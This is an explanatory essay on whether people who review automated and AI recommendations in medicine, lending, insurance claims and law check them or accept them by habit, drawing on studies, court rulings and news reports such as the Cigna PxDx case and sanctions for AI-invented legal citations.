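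According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the drafts containing errors unedited. If that is the range across the four drafts, seven to nine doctors sent each one unedited. Since 13 to 15 left the error in, at least four must have edited each draft and still missed the error.

An edit to an AI draft is weak evidence that a doctor checked it, because a doctor can shorten a reply without opening the patient's record. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors edited AI answers to patients' questions, and one complained of "a maze of information in the AI answers". The researchers sorted the corrections by type, with some counted under more than one. Of these corrections, 63 deleted redundant details, 43 added something missing and nine reworded the text. Only 27 dealt with wrong or ambiguous content.

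In Biro and colleagues' survey, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload. The doctors' errors could reflect trust or inattention. Eighteen messages are again too few for a habit to form, but doctors might bring an old habit to the experiment, such as skimming routine messages before pressing "send". To find out, researchers would need to track whether the doctors opened the patient's record and how long they spent on each draft.

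### The same clinicians over months

Doctors and nurses mostly ignore AI drafts when they can. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed ten months of audit logs from 75 healthcare staff in New York. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* puts the number of patient messages at more than 55,000. Staff used the AI draft 19.4% of the time. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital improved the instructions it gave the model, so the increase is more likely due to better drafts than to repetition.

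The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never got an answer. The researchers estimated that reading a draft added 135% to the time staff spent on a message, according to the trade publication TechTarget. Writing a short reply can then be quicker than checking and approving the draft. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations in which AI drafts often missed clinical context. Any habit clinicians form here may be one of ignoring drafts, much like dismissing alerts.

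*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. In the simulation, by contrast, doctors sent over a third of the wrong drafts untouched. The simulation gave doctors a draft for every message, whereas clinicians in the pilots could choose which drafts to start from.

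The most direct evidence on habit comes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, analysed logs from 1,295 clinicians at a Swedish healthcare provider over 18 months. If clinicians gradually form a habit of signing drafts unread, they should spend less time editing and leave more notes unedited. The researchers compared each user's first two months with the rest of the period:

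| | First two months | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Editing time per note | 84.0 seconds | 84.5 seconds |
| Notes with no recorded edits | 42.4% | 41.2% |

Neither figure moved in the direction expected from a growing habit, but the log has large gaps. It measured editing time from a clinician's first edit to the last, so a clinician who read a draft for two minutes and found nothing wrong had an editing time of zero, the same as one who never read it. An unedited note may also have changed later in the hospital's own record system, or the clinician may have thrown it away.

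The comparison would also miss a habit that formed quickly. In the earlier example based on the catheter alerts, with a learning rate of 5%, habit strength reached 0.95 after 60 responses. A clinician who signs ten AI notes a day would reach 60 in just over a week, so most of the signing in the first two months would be habitual. Comparing each clinician's first ten notes with their next hundred would be a better test.

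The software may also have discouraged a habit. Clinicians had to wait through a review period before moving a note into the patient's record, and managers could see how often staff edited notes. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the scribe, but an independent researcher did the statistical analysis.

In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) used logs from 14 emergency departments in Virginia to compare notes that the same clinicians wrote with and without an AI scribe. Editing time was practically the same (a median difference of 0.17 minutes), although clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI note. The researchers excluded notes that had text but an editing time of zero, which they considered implausible. This would remove any AI note that a clinician signed without editing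 it, so the similar editing times don't establish that clinicians reviewed AI notes as carefully as their own.

Clinicians differ widely in how much they edit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that, across 960 AI notes, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. But individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) likewise found a small group of clinicians who edited very little and another group who edited heavily. The light editors may sign out of habit, but they may also see simpler patients or care less about wording.

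Many unedited notes need no changes. In one pilot, doctors left nearly 15% of notes unedited, and 94.7% of all notes had no serious errors, according to a commentary in Medical Economics (2026). If serious errors are equally common in edited and unedited notes, about eight in every 1,000 notes would contain a serious error and be left unedited (0.053 × 0.149). A doctor who signs a few hundred notes a month would rarely learn of such an error, and learned carelessness could develop as a result.

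In imaging, the closest thing to a study over months looked at how clinicians perform without AI. Sánchez describes this Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

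A habit of trusting AI marks can't directly explain this fall, because there were no marks on the screen to trigger it. Perhaps the endoscopists' older habit of searching had weakened from lack of practice, or they had lost some skill. Sánchez cautions that a change in patients or the season could also be responsible. The study counted adenomas but did not record where the endoscopists looked. People working in cancer care did report less critical review of AI results when Khumalo and Alaqra interviewed them for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (2026).

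### When more overriding would harm patients

Clinicians who override AI more often don't necessarily make better decisions. In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, Swedish researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or in the standard way, by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women while reducing the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

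Doctors using language models have sometimes done worse than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The researchers suggested that physicians might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but, as Sánchez notes, they did not test these explanations.

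The later trials with error-free advice and AI training suggest doctors can do better than this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. But models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so rejecting their advice without a good reason probably harms patients more now than in 2024.

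If a model is right in 92 of 100 cases and a doctor overrides 25 of its recommendations at random, the doctor will on average reject 23 correct recommendations and two wrong ones. Overriding helps only if the doctor checks the recommendations and can pick out the wrong ones.

Experienced staff may be more likely to reject good advice. The qualified radiographers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* trusted AI less than the students did, and the researchers suggest that this could anchor them to their first decision. The same distrust may have protected them when the AI was wrong. Always keeping to the first reading could be as much a habit as always accepting the AI's.

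Edits don't always improve AI output. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care doctors supervised an AI system that interviewed simulated patients and then drafted notes and messages. The doctors accepted the messages in 93.3% of scenarios, with or without edits. They often edited the notes, mostly to shorten them, but independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans. The researchers caution that the usual measures of note quality may not be as reliable for AI-drafted notes as for human-written ones.

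## Reviewers of credit, fraud and insurance recommendations

Loan officers rarely learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so most of a credit model's mistakes can stay hidden from them. Suppose a model recommends approving 800 of 1,000 applicants and refusing the other 200, of whom 120 would have repaid. If the officer accepts every recommendation and 40 of the approved borrowers default, the model has made 160 mistakes, but the officer can learn about only the 40 defaults, which may take months or years to appear.

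Fraud analysts get little feedback too. Monitoring software raises an alert when a payment looks like fraud or money laundering, and an analyst either closes the alert or passes the case on for investigation. Customers who lose money to fraud usually complain, but nobody complains about money laundering that went unnoticed. If 95 of every 100 alerts are false, an analyst who closes them all without looking will be right 95% of the time. With older software, closing an alert means rejecting the software's warning, much as the physicians in Singapore dismissed catheter alerts. If the bank adds an AI system that recommends which alerts to close, closing those alerts means accepting its recommendation.

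Reviewers of credit, fraud and insurance recommendations see the same screen and make the same click many times a day, so accepting a recommendation can easily become a habit. They may also become complacent, because other tasks compete for their attention and many mistakes stay hidden. Reviewers with time targets may also skip checks on purpose to keep up.

Bank staff suspect that unchecked acceptance is common. In a survey described in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, 34% of 230 US bank professionals named automation bias as the greatest human risk to AI safety at their bank, the most common answer. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at a Connecticut bank, told the magazine, "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should." These are impressions, though, and the largest experiment with bankers had quite different results.

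### Bankers who followed AI too little

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would correct a discriminatory AI when lending and hiring. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes to show how well they worked. They also received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to give back, as a measure of how reliably they repaid.

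The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, each chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers randomly gave each participant the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The AI graded each applicant and showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. They knew which kind of AI they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

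Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation, and on average participants with AI earned no more than those without it.

AI advice shifted participants' choices in EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), so its claim that they "largely ignored AI advice" is slightly overstated. Participants without AI favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, which favoured men, participants favoured men too. Their own preferences had about the same influence with or without AI. In interviews, 13 of the professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also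 wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether they or the AI had been right.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it would do better, rather than automation bias. So reviewers don't always accept AI recommendations by default. But participants made only 12 choices, too few to form a habit, and never saw whether the AI had been right, so they had little reason to start trusting it. The applicants' details were already on the screen, so participants also had no documents, such as bank statements, to open and check.

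### When lenders depart from the model

Lenders also depart from models' recommendations in their ordinary work if their employer makes it easy. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. Like banks, these suppliers must decide how much to lend, and they average over 7,000 borrowers each. The credit-scoring company Credit2B gives them a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer.

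In November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of these lenders an on-screen slider that could raise or lower the recommended limit. Over the next three months, the gap between what they lent and what the model recommended grew by 18% more than it did for lenders without the slider.

Many lenders had to include the Credit2B report in each loan's paperwork, and some needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. Moving the slider changed the limit in the report itself, so the paperwork still matched their decision. This suggests lenders had stayed close to the model partly because departing from it was awkward.

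The slider might also have interrupted a habit, since it changed a familiar screen. However, some lenders had already told Credit2B in a survey that they wanted to use their own knowledge of customers. They apparently knew they disagreed with the model, so restrictions seem a more likely explanation than habit.

Lenders given the extra freedom of the slider ended up with customers who paid more reliably, but the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model probably had little information. When several lenders competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more sales.

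Which recommendations reviewers override matters more than how often they override a model. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those made by either the people or the algorithm alone.

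In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more accurate but not much more frequent. Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose reasons seemed to contradict one another, but disagreeing too often made their decisions worse. Their corrections reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad loans.

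At a Chinese lender to small businesses, a loan officer checks every AI recommendation on whether to approve a loan and on what terms. After the AI makes its recommendation, the company assigns the case to an officer at random. The officer spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee handling the application. The officer makes the final decision and must write down the reasons for it.

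*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the profit on loans this company approved in 2024 with the estimated profit on the AI's terms. The officers added to profits on average, but they added less during peak hours, around national holidays, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

The drop during peak hours fits an attention problem better than an established habit. But Chen and colleagues measured profit, not whether officers checked the advice, and a tired officer may override good advice instead of accepting bad advice. They also studied only approved loans, so their results leave out good borrowers officers turned away.

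Chen and colleagues treat an officer's request for financial data that the AI has already processed as a sign of algorithm aversion. Such a request would usually count as checking, since the data could show that the AI was wrong. Officers added less to profits on loans for which they requested this data. They may have asked for it mainly in difficult cases, or they may have been worse than the AI at interpreting it.

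Accepting a model's decision can be sensible if the model is better at the job. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex, risky ones. This makes it hard to decide when a human check is worthwhile, because the cases that seem to need human judgment most may be those where people most often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

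### Cigna's one-second reviews

Loan officers in these studies could look for other evidence, but company procedure may have left doctors at the US health insurer Cigna with nothing to check. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), software that Cigna uses to screen claims for certain tests and treatments. If the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list for that procedure, the software approves payment. If not, a company doctor signs the refusal, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

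According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Former Cigna doctors said they signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one recalled, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

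An average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't prove that doctors rushed every case. A doctor who spent 50 seconds on one unusual claim and ten seconds in total on the other 49 in a batch would have the same average, but nearly all the claims would still have had no meaningful review.

Cigna disputes this account. It describes PxDx as simple code-matching software, without AI or algorithms, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Patients have already had the treatment before the review, and doctors or patients can resubmit or appeal a refused claim. The company adds that the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it screens. Cigna says a doctor reviews each of the others individually and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

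Both sets of figures could be right. If the software approved 94% of claims and the 300,000 refusals were the other 6%, it screened about 5 million claims in those two months. But doctors never saw the claims that the software approved, so the 94% figure doesn't show how carefully they reviewed the rest. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because the doctors were reviewing an automated recommendation either way.

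Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) repeats the 1.2-second figure only as one of the patients' allegations, so the order does not independently confirm it. The court found that three of the six patients' claims had never gone through PxDx. It also dismissed all six patients' claims that Cigna owed them benefits, but let them amend those claims, as Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. The rest of the case could proceed.

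By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the patients file their request to represent a wider class by 29 October 2026. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027, so it has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

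### Is batch approval a habit?

If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors routinely accepted the software's refusals without checking them. We don't need habit to explain this. The procedure did not include the patient's file, so a doctor would have signed the same batch on their first day, before any habit could form.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors. Refusing a claim the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. So the company decided that a check was not worth its cost, although a patient might have to pay for a mistake. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

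Complacency is also a poor explanation. Distraction can't have been the main cause, since even a doctor who gave the screen their full attention would have had no patient file to read. The doctors' checking may still have fallen short of a standard, since Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law.

The doctors also had few chances to discover mistakes. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. One patient, himself a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test, and an outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

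The procedure could still have created a habit. In batches of 50, 121,000 refusals would require about 2,400 signatures, far more practice than the average of 57 alerts per physician in Singapore. Cigna could test this by putting the patient's file on the screen, no longer counting cases and giving doctors time to read. If doctors then read the files, the old procedure was probably the reason they hadn't before. Habit would be a better explanation if newly hired doctors read the files but experienced ones kept signing at the same pace.

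The UTAUT2 habit scale would not help much in this case, because a doctor who agreed with "I must use PxDx" would be describing a requirement of the job.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

European data protection law can apply to routine acceptance whatever its cause. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A credit agency could argue that the article did not cover its scores, because someone at the bank made the final decision.

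A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the agency explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (C-634/21).

The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's final step counted as the decision. The credit agency would not have to explain its score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not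 explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

Article 22 allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also have safeguards, usually including the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the decision. *Better together* cites the ruling as one of two in which the Court linked fairness to human intervention.

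The Court did not say how often a bank must follow a score before it draws strongly on it. A high rate of agreement is useful evidence, but it could also mean that officers independently reach the same conclusion. A bank could find out by hiding the score from officers in a random sample of cases. Suppose two banks each review 100 applicants with low scores:

| Applicants refused | Bank A | Bank B |
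|---|---|---|
| Officers see the documents and the score | 97 | 97 |
| Officers see only the documents | 95 | 60 |

Each bank refuses 97 of these applicants when officers can see the score. At Bank A, officers would have refused nearly all of them without it. At Bank B, the score accounts for 37 of the refusals, which is much stronger evidence that the bank relies heavily on it.

Without such an experiment, a court could ask whether officers had the authority to depart from the score, how often they approved people with low scores, and whether they opened the bank statements before refusing an applicant. Opening a document is only weak evidence that an officer really checked it.

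Under this test, it should not matter whether officers follow the score out of habit, through inattention or because of a bank rule. If they refuse almost everyone with a low score because of that score, the applicant is in the same position whatever the officers' reason for following it. This test is therefore easier to apply than one that requires proof of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias in court.

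### What banks have to record

Banking rules focus on the quality of models and on cases where staff depart from them. In its 2011 guidance on model risk, the US Federal Reserve asked banks to subject their models, though not each recommendation, to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who could get a model changed.

Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation applies to banks that use their own models to rate borrowers when calculating how much capital they need. These banks must document when staff may override a rating and who is responsible for each override, and must analyse how the overridden loans perform. This analysis helps a bank find officers who override good ratings, but not officers who accept every rating without checking, because accepting a rating creates no override to analyse.

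The Chinese lender requires officers to give reasons for every decision, including decisions to accept the AI's recommendation. Officers must also record what they learned in the meeting with the applicant, which is harder to copy from the AI's report than a general reason for agreeing with it.

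## Lawyers and judges

Lawyers put their reasons in writing too, citing earlier cases to support an argument. Some have accepted AI output far too readily. If an AI tool has invented a case, anyone who looks it up can find out, so a lawyer's failure to check is easier to discover than a loan officer's. Judges have more often dealt with a different kind of automated recommendation, a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime, and unlike those lawyers, they have often paid it little attention.

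### How an invented citation reaches a court

Language models tend to give an answer even when none of the options is right. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, showed models passages from US court opinions and asked which of several holdings (rulings on a point of law) the cited case had made. In 1,670 items the right holding was missing, so the correct answer was "none of these". The six models that generate text still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these items. A lawyer who asks for a case to support a weak argument may likewise get one that does not exist.

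*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, describes how five false citations got through a law firm's review. A lawyer at the firm drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, a partner, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them without looking them up. The drafting lawyer corrected the typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. The head of the practice group had also skimmed the second motion, focusing on the facts and headings, and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes.

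None of the three lawyers who handled that motion opened the new cases. The drafting lawyer didn't know the cases came from AI. He told the court that he did "not typically check citations that are added" by his supervisors. The head of the group said that everyone expected whoever added a citation to have verified it. The court publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

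False citations can also pass from one document to the next. The Law Gazette describes an English extradition appeal in which two non-existent cases appeared in the Crown Prosecution Service's (CPS) grounds of opposition and then in another document by junior counsel. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, the CPS told the judge that AI might have been the immediate source, but the "operative cause" was people's failure to verify the cases.

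A lawyer can find out that a case doesn't exist by searching for its name. But Demir reports that in 933 of 2,203 recorded matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. To catch this kind of error, a lawyer has to read the case, which takes much longer.

### Why the number of cases is not a rate

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, lists court decisions about filings that contain AI-invented material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the total at 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and the fourth quarter had 117 by then.

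Charlotin largely credits better AI models for the fall, but Demir cites research in which newer ChatGPT models did not consistently invent fewer citations. The latest counts may also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. If better models explain the fall, lawyers may be checking no more than before.

Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. These people are not professional reviewers. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Judge Elrod (2026) reports 239 cases involving American lawyers by February 2026.

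The database leaves out false citations that no court has noticed or mentioned. According to the ABA Journal, the opposing lawyers in one California appeal seem to have learned of the fabricated citations only when the court raised them. In NPR's *A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination serves as a stark warning*, Charlotin suspected that many courts and parties kept quiet because such cases embarrass everyone involved. But Charlotin told Robert in 2026 that there were not "that many cases, all things considered".

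To turn the count into a rate, we would need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, and nobody has that number. This matters for comparisons as well. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. It would be easy to conclude that lawyers in small firms check less. Suppose that 90 of 100 recorded cases came from small firms:

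| AI-assisted filings by small firms | AI-assisted filings by larger firms | Cases per 10,000 filings, small firms | Cases per 10,000 filings, larger firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 18 | 2 |

In the first row, the rate for lawyers in small firms is no higher than for other lawyers, while in the second it is nine times as high. Pfefferkorn's 90% is consistent with both rows, and small practices make up much of the American legal profession.

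### What lawyers told the courts

Lawyers who explain themselves to a court usually hope for a lighter penalty, so we should treat their explanations with some caution. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements from a lawyer's reply brief. The lawyer first said that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. She admitted to using AI only when the court asked about it directly, and said she had used it only to organise her arguments. Judge Elrod did not find this credible and concluded that the lawyer had taken no steps to verify the brief. The court fined her $2,500.

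Many of the lawyers' earliest explanations cited ignorance. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers said they were "unaware" that AI could invent information, or thought of it as something like a legal database. One lawyer in PC Gamer's *Judge sends hangdog lawyer to AI school after he's caught using ChatGPT* said he had never used AI for legal research before and assumed it would not make up quotes. If that is true, he could not have had a habit of accepting its output.

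Lawyers' claims of ignorance have become harder to believe. Elrod wrote that if ignorance was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so", but lawyers still offer it. In a July 2026 ruling described in NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026), a lawyer blamed dozens of errors on her unfamiliarity with two well-known AI tools. The court noted that she had done little to correct the errors after the other side pointed them out.

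Time pressure can lead even a lawyer who knows the risk to skip checking. Judge Edwards (2026), in *Kattom v. Bondi*, describes a lawyer whose client called late one afternoon, apparently about to be deported. The lawyer drafted an emergency request with ChatGPT and filed it the next morning, citing cases that did not exist. He had never used generative AI before but understood that it could invent cases. The court praised his honesty and fined him $1,000. This is good evidence that a lawyer can accept AI output unchecked without any previous practice, though one who skips checks in every emergency could eventually form a habit of it.

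Reliance on other people seems to be the most common explanation for unchecked AI output in court filings. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects lawyers' statements from court records, in which they most often blamed their assistants. For example, a Florida lawyer hired a freelance paralegal to draft a brief, then read and filed it without looking at the cases it cited. SAN's *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that three lawyers in Kansas signed a colleague's AI-assisted briefs without checking them. A lawyer who relies on someone else's draft may not know that it contains AI output to review.

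Few lawyers describe their failure to check as routine, perhaps because a routine failure sounds worse than a single lapse. The drafting lawyer in *Johnson v. Dunn* came closest when he told the court about his "normal practice". In another case, according to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments in a firm's immigration briefs, and the firm's lawyers did not vet the citations. A federal appeals court suspended the lawyers from practising before it for six months.

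### Routine without a habit of accepting AI

The Alabama firm's routine was harmless for years. After the false citations were discovered, the firm paid outside lawyers to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings going back to April 2023. They found no others that were fabricated or irrelevant. If opening a cited case takes five minutes, checking all 2,400 would take 200 hours and find five false ones. Checking only the five from ChatGPT would take 25 minutes, but the lawyer who signed didn't know where they had come from.

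This kind of experience should produce learned carelessness, since skipping the check had apparently never caused a problem. It could also have produced a habit, with a supervisor's edits prompting the drafting lawyer to correct the typing and file. We don't know how much practice he had. The head of the group called it "rare" for the partner to add citations, but also told the court that there were "a lot of occasions" when the two of them inserted authorities from earlier briefs.

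If it was a habit, it was a habit of trusting colleagues, and the firm had developed it before anyone there used ChatGPT. A UTAUT2 survey would not have found it. The drafting lawyer said he had never used a public chatbot to find citations for a court, so he would probably have scored low on habit for ChatGPT.

The partner who used ChatGPT said these were the only two times he had failed to verify its citations. He had been using it since about March 2024 for questions about diet, family trips and colleges. He may have got used to accepting its answers at home, then done the same at work because the screen looked the same. This is a guess, and his statement is also consistent with a deliberate shortcut.

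The strongest sign of a habit would be for a lawyer to keep filing unchecked citations after learning that they were unreliable. Something like this happened in the *Flycatcher* case, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. A lawyer whose brief contained false citations included more in his response to the court's warning, and again in a new brief. Pfefferkorn also mentions a lawyer whom courts called out in four cases within 30 days.

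These lawyers resemble the rats that kept pressing the bar for food they no longer wanted, but there are explanations other than habit for their repeated errors. The court in *Flycatcher* found bad faith, so the lawyer may not have cared. The lawyer with four cases may have filed all four documents before the first court objected. A lawyer who doesn't know how to check a citation properly will also repeat the error, however hard they try.

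### Law students and document reviewers

Experiments can measure errors that court records miss. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with Vincent AI (a tool that retrieves legal sources), or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and sped up most tasks. Students with o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those with Vincent AI handed in about as much of it as students without AI.

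Finished work can contain fewer errors because the tool made fewer, even if the student checked less effectively. A student who catches five of one tool's ten errors hands in five, while a student who catches neither of another tool's two errors hands in only two. To measure checking, the researchers would have to compare each tool's output with what the student handed in, or log which sources the student opened. The students also worked on only a few set tasks, so they had little opportunity to form a habit.

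Lawyers sometimes leave AI output unchecked as a matter of policy. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for relevant ones. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared people who read every document with software-assisted methods in which people read an average of 1.9% of them. The software-assisted methods were at least as good overall.

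The lawyers can then check a random sample of the documents that the software rejected. If 2% of the rejected documents are relevant, a sample of 500 should contain about ten relevant ones. The lawyers accept nearly every individual decision unchecked, but the sample could still show that the software is wrong. Sampling would work badly for a brief with 20 citations, because a single invented case can lead to a sanction.

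### Judges who went back to their old practice

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. The default for defendants with low or moderate scores became release without payment. Judges could depart from it if they gave a reason.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studies the effects of risk assessment with data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released before trial rose only a little. These changes faded over time, and Stevenson writes that judges returned to their previous habits.

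Judges followed the recommendation less as they saw more scores, whereas they should have followed it more if they had been forming a habit of accepting it. One explanation is that they had set bail for years before the law, with the same kinds of charges and defendants as cues. Following the default at first took deliberate effort, and they returned to their older response when that effort lapsed.

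Stevenson uses "habits" in the everyday sense, however, and did not measure whether the judges decided automatically. They may have had reasons to change back, since more defendants missed court or committed crimes while awaiting trial after the law took effect. A judge hears about a released defendant who commits a crime but rarely learns that a detained defendant would have caused no trouble, just as a loan officer rarely learns that a refused applicant would have repaid. Judges who learn from this one-sided feedback will tend to become stricter even if they think carefully about every case.

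Judges appointed after 2011 would be a useful comparison. They had no earlier practice of setting bail in Kentucky to return to, so if habit caused the other judges to drift away from the default, the newer judges should have kept following it. If they drifted away too, feedback or public pressure would be a better explanation.

A judge who departs from a score has not necessarily checked it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges departed from the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in mostly white counties also changed their practice more after the law than judges in more racially mixed counties. If departures came only from careful review of the evidence, we would not expect judges to treat similar defendants differently by race.

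An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives the clearest evidence of how much a score influences decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomized whether the judge saw a risk assessment for each case. Showing the assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. The same test would show whether a bank relies on a credit score or merely agrees with it.

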